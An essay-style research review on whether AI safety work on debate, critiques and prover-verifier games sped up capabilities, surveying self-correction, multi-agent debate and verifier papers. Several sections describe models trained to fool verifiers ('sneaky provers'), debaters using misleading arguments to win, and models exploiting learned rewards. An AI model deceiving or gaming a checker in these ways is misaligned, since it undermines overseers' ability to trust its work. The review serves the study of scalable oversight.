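Researchers with no particular interest in supervision arrived at similar methods by considering how people write. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) published *PEER* two months after Saunders and colleagues' paper. They observed that language models produce a text in one pass, whereas people draft, comment and revise. The team, from Meta and several universities, wanted a model that could help people write.

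Schick and colleagues needed examples of criticism followed by revision, and found them in Wikipedia's edit history. Volunteers change an article and leave a short comment, such as a note that they removed a claim without a source. Their model, PEER, learned to plan an edit, make it, explain it and repeat the cycle. Since most texts have no edit history, they also trained a model to work backwards from a finished text to a plausible earlier draft, which gave them artificial examples from other kinds of writing.

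In one session, PEER came close to criticising its own answer. A user asked it to add information about a scandal that did not exist, and it invented one about internet censorship. In the next step, without any instruction from the user, PEER wrote the plan "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the sentence.

PEER was unimpressive, though, at producing better text without human help. The introductions it wrote to Wikipedia articles on its own overlapped slightly less with the real ones than those of an ordinary model trained on the same data (37.7 against 38.4 on a standard measure). PEER was more faithful to its sources, and its overlap score improved when people gave it plans, even very generic ones.

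The table compares the work on critique and revision at the three companies.

| Date | Work | Institution | Stated purpose | Relation to oversight research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | OpenAI | Help people evaluate answers | Names debate as a source of the idea |
| August 2022 | Schick and colleagues | Meta, with universities | Help people write and edit | Not mentioned in its review of related work |
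| December 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Anthropic | Train a harmless assistant that isn't evasive, with fewer human labels | Cites Saunders and colleagues |
| July 2024 | McAleese and colleagues | OpenAI | Help people find errors in code | Builds on Saunders and colleagues, and cites debate |

PEER is the best evidence here of independent invention. Its review of related work covers text editing, instruction-following, collaborative writing and self-training, each with its own literature. Schick and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from February 2022, so their project was probably under way by the time OpenAI's paper came out four months later.

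*Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (November 2022) introduced a method that did not need written criticism. One model, the generator, writes a first attempt, and a second model, the corrector, proposes changes. A scoring function rates both versions. Whenever a change raises the score, the two versions become a training example for the corrector, and training favours pairs in which the versions are similar. The improved corrector then generates further attempts, and the cycle repeats. The method requires only a score, much as AlphaZero requires only the result of a game.

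Two methods that required no training appeared in March 2023. *Self-Refine* (2023) uses one model and three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second for feedback on that answer, and the third for a new answer that uses the feedback. The second and third prompts repeat until the output is good enough or the process reaches the user's limit on rounds. The method can make a dull reply more engaging, for example, or a slow program faster. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), it was inspired by the way people revise a draft.

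*Reflexion* (2023) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. After an attempt, the agent receives feedback from its environment, which may only indicate success or failure. It writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads this before trying again. The paper reports improvements of 22 percentage points on decision-making tasks after twelve rounds, 20% on questions that require combining facts, and up to 11% on Python programming. It describes the method as reinforcement learning in words, a substitute for retraining a very large model that takes less computation.

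These two methods appeared after the papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the papers could have influenced them. However, it is hard to believe that either method needed that influence. A method made up of three prompts is easy to think of once models can follow the prompts, and by 2022 they could. Saunders and colleagues tried InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, for comparison and found its critiques surprisingly helpful, although nobody had trained it on their task. They also thought that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work. Anyone with access to such a model could have discovered that its critiques were helpful by asking it to find the mistakes in its last answer.

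Without work on debate or on critiques for oversight, self-critique by prompting would therefore probably have arrived at most a few months later. This is a judgement based on the timing of PEER and the simplicity of the later methods, and a researcher who gave more weight to the order of publication might estimate a longer delay. How much the delay would have mattered depends on how well the methods worked.

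### Why early self-correction disappointed

Self-criticism often did not work for reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without new information from outside. Models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning this way, and their answers sometimes got worse.

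This does not contradict the gains in *Reflexion*, whose agents received feedback from their environment on whether they had succeeded. Once a model has been told that its answer was wrong, it can safely look for another one. But a model that is only asked to check its answer has to judge for itself whether the answer is wrong, and if it can't tell, it may replace a good answer with a bad one.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured both effects on a set of mathematics problems. Before the new training, the model fixed 9.5% of its wrong answers at the second attempt but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15.8% of cases. After training with the paper's method, SCoRe, it fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 1.4% of cases. Most of the change came from keeping right answers. Second attempts were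 then 4.4 percentage points more accurate than first attempts, which the paper describes as the first significantly positive result of its kind.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model to imitate corrections, using pairs of a wrong attempt and a corrected one. It learned to repair faulty programs it was given almost as well as SCoRe did, but became worse at correcting its own programs. A model seems to need practice on the mistakes it characteristically makes. With SCoRe, the model practised on its own attempts. Its second attempts then scored 12.2 points higher than its first on a programming test it had not trained on.

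For most of the period in which safety research could have given self-critique a head start, therefore, it did little for the kind of reasoning that labs most wanted to improve. A lab that adopted it a few months early would have gained somewhat better prose and perhaps better-behaved agents. Self-correction later began to improve results in mathematics because of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the same resource that made self-play work in Go.

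### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek went further by dropping explicit training in self-correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, began as a base model that had only learned to predict text, and DeepSeek gave it no human-written examples of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it, DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and for using the required format. A program checked the answers against the known solution or by running the code.

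As training continued, R1-Zero began to re-examine and correct its steps before answering, although nobody rewarded it for criticising itself. This is probably because, on long problems, a model reaches the right answer more often when it catches its own mistakes. Rewarding right answers therefore strengthens the habit of checking, whether or not developers intend it.

This is strong evidence that labs did not need critique research to get models that check their own work. The training used no critic, no examples of criticism and no judge to persuade. It required a capable base model, many problems with checkable answers, and enough computing power for the model to practise on them. All three would exist even if nobody had worked on debate.

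R1-Zero is limited as evidence in two ways. Its training text surely contained many examples of people catching their own mistakes, and may by then have included output from models that other labs had trained to revise their answers, so some earlier work on self-critique could have influenced it. It also appeared two and a half years after Saunders and colleagues published, so it can show which ingredients were sufficient but not how early a lab would have combined them. However, the critique papers did not supply any of the scarce ingredients, so a lab in 2022 that knew all about critiques would still have had to wait for a better base model.

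R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mostly English and Chinese, because the program that scored it checked only the final answer and the layout, not whether a person could follow the steps in between. For R1, the model it meant people to use, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. A later stage also trained the model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

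A model's reasoning can be readable without giving a person a usable critique. When a model checks its work to get the right answer, it can drop a bad step without explaining what was wrong with it. When it writes a critique for a judge, it has to show where the error is in terms the judge can verify, without raising false ones. It also has to do this when it has a reason to leave an error in. Rewards for correct answers don't directly train any of these abilities, and they are unavailable for the open-ended tasks where supervisors need the most help. The gap that Saunders and colleagues measured between models' ability to recognise flawed answers (D) and their ability to explain the flaws (C) could therefore grow as models get better at checking themselves, unless someone trains them to report what they find.

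## Several models debating to reach a better answer

A model that overlooks its own mistakes may still correct them after reading another model's answer. In May 2023, three research groups published methods that rely on this. Their timing helps test whether the methods were invented independently of safety research. If people needed the 2018 debate proposal to think of such methods, the papers should show some sign of its influence. The size of the improvement also matters, because a method that barely improves answers can't have sped up AI much.

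### Gems and downloads

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments with three copies of the model behind ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Each time before a copy updated its answer, they told it to treat the others' answers as additional advice.

One of their examples, with two agents, is a word problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The second agent directly calculates 140 rubies, 280 emeralds, and 595 gems in total. The first uses its variable inconsistently, tries out some values, and gets 225. After reading the other solution, it uses the correct count of 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds, which gives 560 gems. The second agent keeps its answer of 595. In the last round,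 the first agent writes that it agrees with the second, and both answer 595.

It isn't clear why the first agent changed its answer. It never mentions the stray 35, so it may have followed the argument or given in to an agent that repeated itself. One agent also had the right answer from the start, so a third independent attempt might have given that answer a two-to-one majority.

Another example is harder to explain as voting, because neither model started with the right answer. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answers 120 minutes, adding 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart, and 60 for the remaining 120 GB. This leaves out the time needed to download the first 80 GB again. Google's Bard answers 100 minutes, which is also wrong,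 but its explanation correctly states that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. After reading this, ChatGPT replaces its 60 minutes with 100 and gets 160, the right answer. On 20 problems of this kind, Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

In the main comparison, Du and colleagues used 100 problems of each type.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
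|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then self-critique | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Three answers and a majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Three copies debating | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate beat voting by a wide margin on arithmetic. On grade-school maths it won by four problems in a hundred, which is about the margin of error the paper gives for each score. The comparison also favoured debate, because the vote used three answers while the debaters wrote at least six.

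Debate also improved factual accuracy. The share of known facts that appeared correctly in short biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% to 73.8%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 63.9% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues did not try voting on these tests because the answers were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so they could have counted votes there.

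### Where the idea came from

Du and colleagues say they drew inspiration from *The Society of Mind*, a 1980s book in which Marvin Minsky explains intelligence as the joint product of many simple agents. They also compare their method to checking an exam answer by working it out in two ways and looking for the mistake if the results differ.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* cites the 2018 proposal in its review of related work, introducing it with the words "Most similar to our work" and noting that people assess the debates in the 2018 version. That phrase is weak evidence of a debt, because the next paragraph also uses it for two papers about combining different pretrained models. One of those, *Composing Ensembles of Pre-trained Models via Iterative Consensus* (2022), is by the same five people. Since they had already published on getting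 several models to reach a consensus, they didn't need the oversight literature to think that copies of a chatbot might do the same.

The debate proposal may still have influenced Du and colleagues. Apart from the link through Mordatch, one of the five, they cite two papers on learning from human preferences that share authors with the debate proposal, so they clearly knew these researchers' work.

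*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), from Tencent AI Lab and two Chinese universities, has the design closest to the 2018 proposal but doesn't cite it. One debater proposes an answer and another disputes it in front of a judge. After each round, the judge decides whether the right answer has come up. If it hasn't, the debate continues, and if it reaches a fixed limit, the judge picks an answer from what both sides have written.

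Liang and colleagues started from a failure of self-critique, the approach *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* had taken two months earlier. They noticed that a model which is confident in a wrong answer tends to repeat it when asked to reflect, and they call this "Degeneration-of-Thought". In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many times a circle revolves when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn to the tempting answer of three. When the model reflected on its answer of three, it listed reasons why three was correct, but in the debate the opposing side pointed out the extra turn.

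Liang and colleagues present debate as a basic feature of human problem-solving and do not cite the 2018 paper. They describe the methods of Du and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues as concurrent with theirs. Their judge is normally the same model as the debaters, so their setup does not test whether a weaker model can supervise stronger ones. They mention alignment only in their last sentence, as a possible topic for future work.

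*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) takes its idea from the courtroom. One model makes a claim, for instance that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. A second model, the examiner, can't look anything up, so it asks questions that might expose a contradiction. It asks who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether other gods are associated with marriage. The first model answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, contradicting its claim, and the examiner rejects the claim. The same model can play both parts.

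When ChatGPT played both roles and the majority verdict of three examinations was used, the method caught 84% of false claims on one set of questions, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Telling the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught only 61% of false claims. Cohen and colleagues, who worked at Tel Aviv University and Google, had read at least some safety research. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Christiano co-wrote, on the reliability of models, but they don't cite the debate proposal.

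The three groups did share a new model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheap enough to query many times and good enough to read another model's reasoning and respond to it. Cohen and colleagues note that their method needs models that can follow instructions and reason over fairly long texts, and that mostly larger models could do this. The new model explains the papers' shared timing better than the 2018 debate proposal does. Some of these researchers may still have picked up the idea of AI debate without reading that proposal. But two of the groups name courts and human debates as their sources, and these are much older than AI debate.

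Without any research on debate for oversight, both Liang and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues would therefore probably have published about when they did. Someone would also have tried Du and colleagues' simpler arrangement, perhaps a few weeks or months later than they did.

### Voting with the same budget

Majority voting is a strong rival to debate because right answers coincide, while wrong ones tend to differ. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. The probability that at least two of three attempts are right is

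0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and the probability that at least five of nine are right is 0.90. Real attempts share some of their mistakes, so the actual gain is usually smaller. On the other hand, when wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Wang and others introduced voting for language models in 2022, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* puts its gain on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems that Du and colleagues used, at 17.9 points.

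In their paper on self-correction, Huang and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment with the same prompts. They used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100 and compared debate with voting over the same number of answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
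| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

The second round of debate did not improve the score, while adding three more votes raised the voting score by almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that "debate" was a misleading name for the method. They saw it as another way to make several answers consistent, with the models choosing the winner themselves instead of someone counting votes.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) at the AI company InstaDeep tested more methods and more subjects. They ran GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, mostly in medicine, science and commonsense reasoning. When each method used its best settings, Du and colleagues' debate method beat voting on two sets, tied on two and lost on three. For example, debate scored 64% and voting 60% on medical licensing questions, but debate scored 73% and voting 78% on the clinical part of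 MMLU. These comparisons do not hold compute exactly equal. Smit and colleagues instead plotted accuracy against cost, and found that spending more did not reliably help beyond a certain point.

Smit and colleagues also tested Liang and colleagues' debate method on the questions from its original experiment. In that experiment, debate raised accuracy on 50 counter-intuitive problems from 20% to 36%, compared with 30% for voting. In a later version of the paper, with 200 problems, debate raised accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, compared with 29.5% for voting. Smit and colleagues added two suggested answers to each of the 50 problems and had the models choose between them. The best scores of the seven methods they tested were between 48% and 56%, about what guessing would achieve, so the retest neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

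Later work mostly agrees that voting explains much of the improvement. According to *Statistical Scouting*, Choi and others attribute most of debate's gains to voting alone in *Debate or Vote* (2025). *Statistical Scouting*'s own experiments give debate only a slight advantage on average. Tillmann (2025) is more positive in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finding that systems of several models often beat a single one, but that is a much easier test than beating a vote. He also notes that these systems are more expensive to run and that the field lacks direct comparisons. For the same reason, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) argued that researchers should report the computing budget along with the score.

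Wunderlich and colleagues fairly object that earlier comparisons, such as the rerun by Huang and colleagues, used the numbers of agents and rounds that Du and colleagues had happened to choose, and that other combinations might use the same compute better. When Wunderlich and colleagues looked for the best combinations, debate slightly outperformed voting, by the 1.3 points mentioned earlier. However, mixture-of-agents consistently did better than debate. In this method, several models also answer in parallel and later models build on their answers, but the models keep no memory of earlier rounds. Most of the benefit of using several models may therefore not require debate.

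Debate sometimes corrects a wrong majority, which a vote can't do. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. Teams made up of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Debate still had no overall advantage, because nine independent answers produce fewer wrong majorities than three do.

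### Arguing to win

Researchers who only want better answers have found that the zero-sum contest of the 2018 proposal often gets in the way.

Smit and colleagues tested the method of Liang and colleagues, in which the second debater has to object even when the first answer is right. On average, the final answers were worse than the first debater's initial ones. When Smit and colleagues changed the prompts so that agents agreed more often, accuracy rose above that of every non-debate method they had tested. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many tasks, including some with images. Debate in the style of Du and colleagues usually did better than a single model, but adversarial versions often did worse than one. The paper attributes this to forced opposition, which introduces conflicting arguments that disrupt sound reasoning.

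*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how both competitive and consensus-seeking debates can go wrong. In a competitive debate, agents face no penalty for misleading arguments, so they will use them if that helps them win. Agents that seek consensus may drop a disagreement that contained useful information. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding agents for informative and truthful messages in a game that both can win. In their tests, which included finding errors in answers, this worked better than either of the older styles.

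Some disagreement helps models reach better answers. Du and colleagues found that their agents were rather too agreeable and suggested that training on human preferences might be the cause. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Liang and colleagues got their best translations when the debaters were allowed but not required to disagree, and quality fell when the debaters had to dispute every point.

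These results separate the part of debate that labs would want anyway from the part that came from oversight research. Letting models read and correct each other's answers requires no theory of debate. Irving and colleagues added the zero-sum contest to keep agents honest when the judge can't check their claims. A lab that wants higher scores on questions with known answers has little reason to adopt the contest, and the evidence here suggests that it would often do better without it.

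### Advice for one agent at a time

Researchers have continued to improve multi-agent debate, so its early results may understate what it can do. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, observe that agents in an ordinary debate see everyone's answers, but no agent is assigned to examine a particular one. In their method, TrueMAD, each agent writes separate advice to every other agent before anyone revises. The advice can support a step, dispute it, or ask a question, and the recipient can ignore it.

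The test of TrueMAD used an open model with 30 billion parameters, four agents and five rounds. On AIME, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, a single model answered 23.1% correctly, agents in an ordinary debate 29.8%, and agents using TrueMAD 35.4%. TrueMAD's gains over ordinary debate were smaller on graduate-level science questions (58.0% against 54.1%) and on questions about common misconceptions (79.3% against 77.9%).

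Bao and colleagues also measured how agents change their answers, dividing the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round by the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. In ordinary debate on AIME this ratio was 0.85, so a right agent was more likely to become wrong than a wrong agent was to become right. Accuracy could still rise because most agents started out wrong, so more agents could improve than get worse. With targeted advice the ratio rose to 1.96.

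Two controls with the same number of additional model calls tested whether the improvement came merely from extra computation. In one, agents received general notes on the group's answers, and in the other, each agent criticised its own answer three times. TrueMAD beat these by 2.6 and 3.2 points on average, so it seems to matter that the advice comes from another agent and addresses a specific answer. But both controls were also forms of debate. TrueMAD uses 68 model calls per question, because four agents debate for five rounds and every pair exchanges advice before each revision. The main comparisons don't include a vote among 68 independent answers, so although TrueMAD is better than other forms of debate, it has not yet passed the test that ordinary debate failed in the rerun by Huang and colleagues.

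This research has become so separate from work on oversight that *Beyond Answer Sharing* cites Minsky's book, Du and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and more than a dozen other papers on multi-agent debate, but not the 2018 proposal.

### Training on debates

Du and colleagues also suggested having a model debate with copies of itself, then training it on the improved answers so that it gives them without a debate. Most of the computation for debating would then happen during training, and the developer could repeat the process with the better model. Researchers are now working on combining debate with training. Bao and colleagues cite two papers from 2026. *Latent Agents*, by Yi, Mueller and Lee, is about training a model to internalise multi-agent debate, and a paper by Liu and others is about using reinforcement learning to prepare reasoning models for debate.

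If such training works well, it could be the most valuable use of debate, because the trained model would have the benefit of nine answers while writing only one, which takes less compute than a debate or a vote.

But a developer can do the same with voting, by sampling nine answers, taking the most common one, and training the model on it. To show that debate itself made the difference, an experiment would have to give both methods the same budget for producing training data and then compare the trained models. Debate might produce the better model if its transcripts contain something that voting discards, such as an explanation of why a tempting answer is wrong. It might also do worse, because agents often converge on a wrong answer and, as Du and colleagues observed, confidently affirm it. A model trained on those debates would learn to state the mistake confidently. Where a computer can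 check the answers, a lab needs neither method, because it can reward correct answers directly, as DeepSeek did.

### What a small gain implies

Suppose that the 2018 proposal did bring multi-agent debate forward. During the head start, a lab would have had debate in place of the best alternative with the same computing budget, and by 2022 that alternative was already a majority vote. Let *g* be debate's advantage over the alternative, in points on some test, and let *r* be the number of points by which models were improving each month anyway. The head start then put the lab at most

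*g* / *r* months

ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead also disappears once others find the method, so the length of the head start mainly determines how long the lead lasts.

In the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, *g* was 1.3 points. If models were otherwise improving by, say, one point a month, debate would have put a lab about forty days ahead. In the rerun by Huang and colleagues, *g* was about −5 points with nine answers, so a lab would have done better to keep voting. A head start of two years wouldn't change either number, so the small gain weakens the worry about acceleration even if Du and colleagues owed everything to Irving and colleagues.

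The estimate could be too low for very hard problems. If a model almost always makes the same mistake, more votes only confirm it, while in a debate one agent with the right idea might persuade the others. Bao and colleagues found that targeted advice helped most when at least half of the agents began with a wrong answer. In those cases it scored 7.1 points higher than ordinary debate, about twice the usual gain. Most of the equal-compute tests also used models well below today's frontier, and stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument.

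A larger gap in the evidence concerns work that has no single right answer, such as a biography, a research report or a large program. Models can't vote for the most common version because no two drafts are the same, and the advantage of having them read and correct each other could be much greater than 1.3 points. Commercial multi-agent systems often do this kind of work. The natural alternative is to have one model write several drafts and another choose the best, but its success depends on how well the second model can tell good work from bad.

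## Verifiers trained against models that try to fool them

A lab can use a good verifier to choose the best of several drafts, or to reward a model in training for work that no simple program can score. Both uses make models more capable, so verifiers are the most plausible way that safety research on debate could have helped a frontier lab. In July 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI published a method that trains a verifier against a model that tries to fool it. About a year later, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI. However, OpenAI had been training verifiers since 2021 for reasons unrelated to debate, and that earlier work explains most of what followed.

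### A prover that always argues for yes

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, introduced the game that OpenAI's researchers later adapted. The game has two neural networks, a verifier and a prover. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly but is too weak to do it alone. Training rewards the more powerful prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is right. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the right answer is no.

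Let x be the question, y the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and z the prover's message. If p(y | x, z) is the probability the verifier gives to answer y, the two networks minimise

verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = −log p(1 | x, z)

The losses are identical when y = 1 and conflict when y = 0. In a good outcome, the verifier has two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. It is complete, meaning some prover can always convince it of a true yes, and sound, meaning no prover can ever convince it of a false one.

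Whether the game produces a complete and sound verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best option is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would learn to interpret anything informative. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it has to choose a strategy that works against whatever the prover tries. They proved that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, provided that a complete and sound strategy exists.

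The experiments were tiny. In one, a small image contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, without success. A verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same test.

Anil and colleagues cite the 2018 debate proposal and explain how their work differs. Their game has only one debater, and they wanted to discover reliable ways of proving things, whereas Irving and colleagues relied on an opponent to keep each debater honest. Both groups started from complexity theory, so the game could easily have come directly from there, although Anil and colleagues clearly knew the debate literature.

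### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training continued. Rewarding correctness but not readability later caused a similar problem in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese.

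The remedy was a game with three roles.

| Role | Model | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | Large | Correct solutions that the verifier rates highly |
| Sneaky prover | The same large model with a different prompt | Wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly |
| Verifier | Much smaller, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute | Rating correct solutions above wrong ones |

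Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. From the second round on, these include solutions by the previous rounds' provers.
2. The provers practise against this verifier, which stays fixed.
3. Their new solutions go into the training data, and the next round starts with a fresh verifier and a fresh prover.

To compute a prover's reward, the researchers take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Call the result V′. Then

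reward = V′, if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′, if V′ > 0 and it doesn't

reward = −1, if V′ ≤ 0

The helpful prover is supposed to write solutions with correct answers, and the sneaky prover solutions with wrong ones. A sneaky prover therefore loses reward if it writes a convincing correct solution. A program checks each answer against a known one, so the game needs problems that already have an answer key.

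Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single slip, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, they could check its work about as well as the starting model's, although it solved substantially more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

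The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They chart its size but give no percentage in the text. They think their measurement may overstate the loss, because they trained the model's working to be readable. A lab could instead let one model reason without that constraint and train a second to rewrite the result as a clear proof. The other evidence all comes from one fairly easy set of problems, and the finding that sneaky solutions increasingly fooled people comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

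### What a lab would want from the game

A lab that only wants correct answers to maths problems would do better without this game, since rewarding correct answers directly produced a more accurate model. The verifier is the more valuable product. A model trained to get high scores from a verifier tends to find and exploit the verifier's mistakes, so a verifier that resists this is useful.

Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers to test how easily the verifiers could be fooled. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Smaller verifiers were fooled sooner, though they also improved.

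But the same paper includes a simpler way to toughen a verifier, with no sneaky prover. The researchers rewarded a single prover only for pleasing the verifier, let it train until its solutions were mostly wrong, and added those solutions to the verifier's next training set. This also generally made the verifiers harder to exploit, although they did not always resist the other attacks better. Anybody who trains a model against a learned reward will run into exploits and has an obvious reason to retrain the reward model on them. The simpler method did not visibly help people check solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study that also had design flaws.

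The size of the verifier also matters more for oversight than for capabilities. Using a verifier as large as the prover produced a strong prover, but people found its solutions hard to follow. A safety researcher uses a small verifier as a stand-in for a person, but a lab that wants good rewards would normally use the best verifier it has.

In this case, the method clearly came from safety research. Kirchner and colleagues credit Anil's group with the game, discuss debate as a related method of scalable oversight, and compare their own set-up to consultancy because the judge never sees both sides at once. It is less clear whether labs needed this work to get good verifiers.

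### Verifiers for maths problems

The main alternative line of work began two months after the original prover-verifier paper, with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wanted to make OpenAI's GPT-3 better at grade-school maths. They estimated that, if they relied on training it to imitate correct solutions, they would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They therefore looked for a more efficient method.

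In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021), OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier to predict the labels. On a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered by itself.

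Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. They suggest that a large enough search turns up wrong solutions that happen to fool the verifier. Anyone who used a verifier heavily in 2021 could therefore have seen the problem that sneaky provers address.

They cite neither the debate proposal nor the prover-verifier paper. They do cite a 2020 system that ranks possible story continuations by human preference. They also cite work by Shen and others, who trained one model both to write and to rank maths solutions, and describe it as concurrent and closely related. Since two groups developed the method at nearly the same time, it is very unlikely that its development depended on any one paper, let alone on debate.

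A verifier trained only on final answers will give high scores to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and collected 800,000 labels. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06.

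This verifier picked a correct solution from a large pool for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting, a lead of 11.6 points over voting. Again assuming progress of one point a month, the earlier formula, *g* / *r*, puts a lab with such a verifier almost a year ahead, compared with about forty days for debate. The tests differ, and scoring every solution takes some extra compute, but a head start in verifiers could clearly matter much more than one in multi-agent debate.

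Safety researchers had some part in this work. Leike is a co-author, as are two others who later worked on the prover-verifier paper. Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising each step is also good for alignment, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But the direct predecessor of their work was a 2022 paper in which Uesato and others compared the same two kinds of supervision, and the gain in accuracy was reason enough for a lab to pursue the idea. By the end of 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* listed step-by-step verification among methods for making trained models more capable.

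They also found an easier substitute for a model that tries to deceive. To get the most out of each label, they had people label wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing examples this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. They didn't have to train a model to write misleading solutions, because ordinary sampling produced enough of them.

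Later work reduced the need for people. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) generates labels for steps automatically, because hiring experts to write them is hard to scale. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, trained verifiers to reason in words before answering whether a solution is correct. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the pair. One wrong solution leaves out the word "each" and gives a total of $8. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the one that reasoned in words worked out the correct price of $16 and scored it 0.0015. Using such a verifier to choose among solutions raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on grade-school math problems from 73% to 93.4%.

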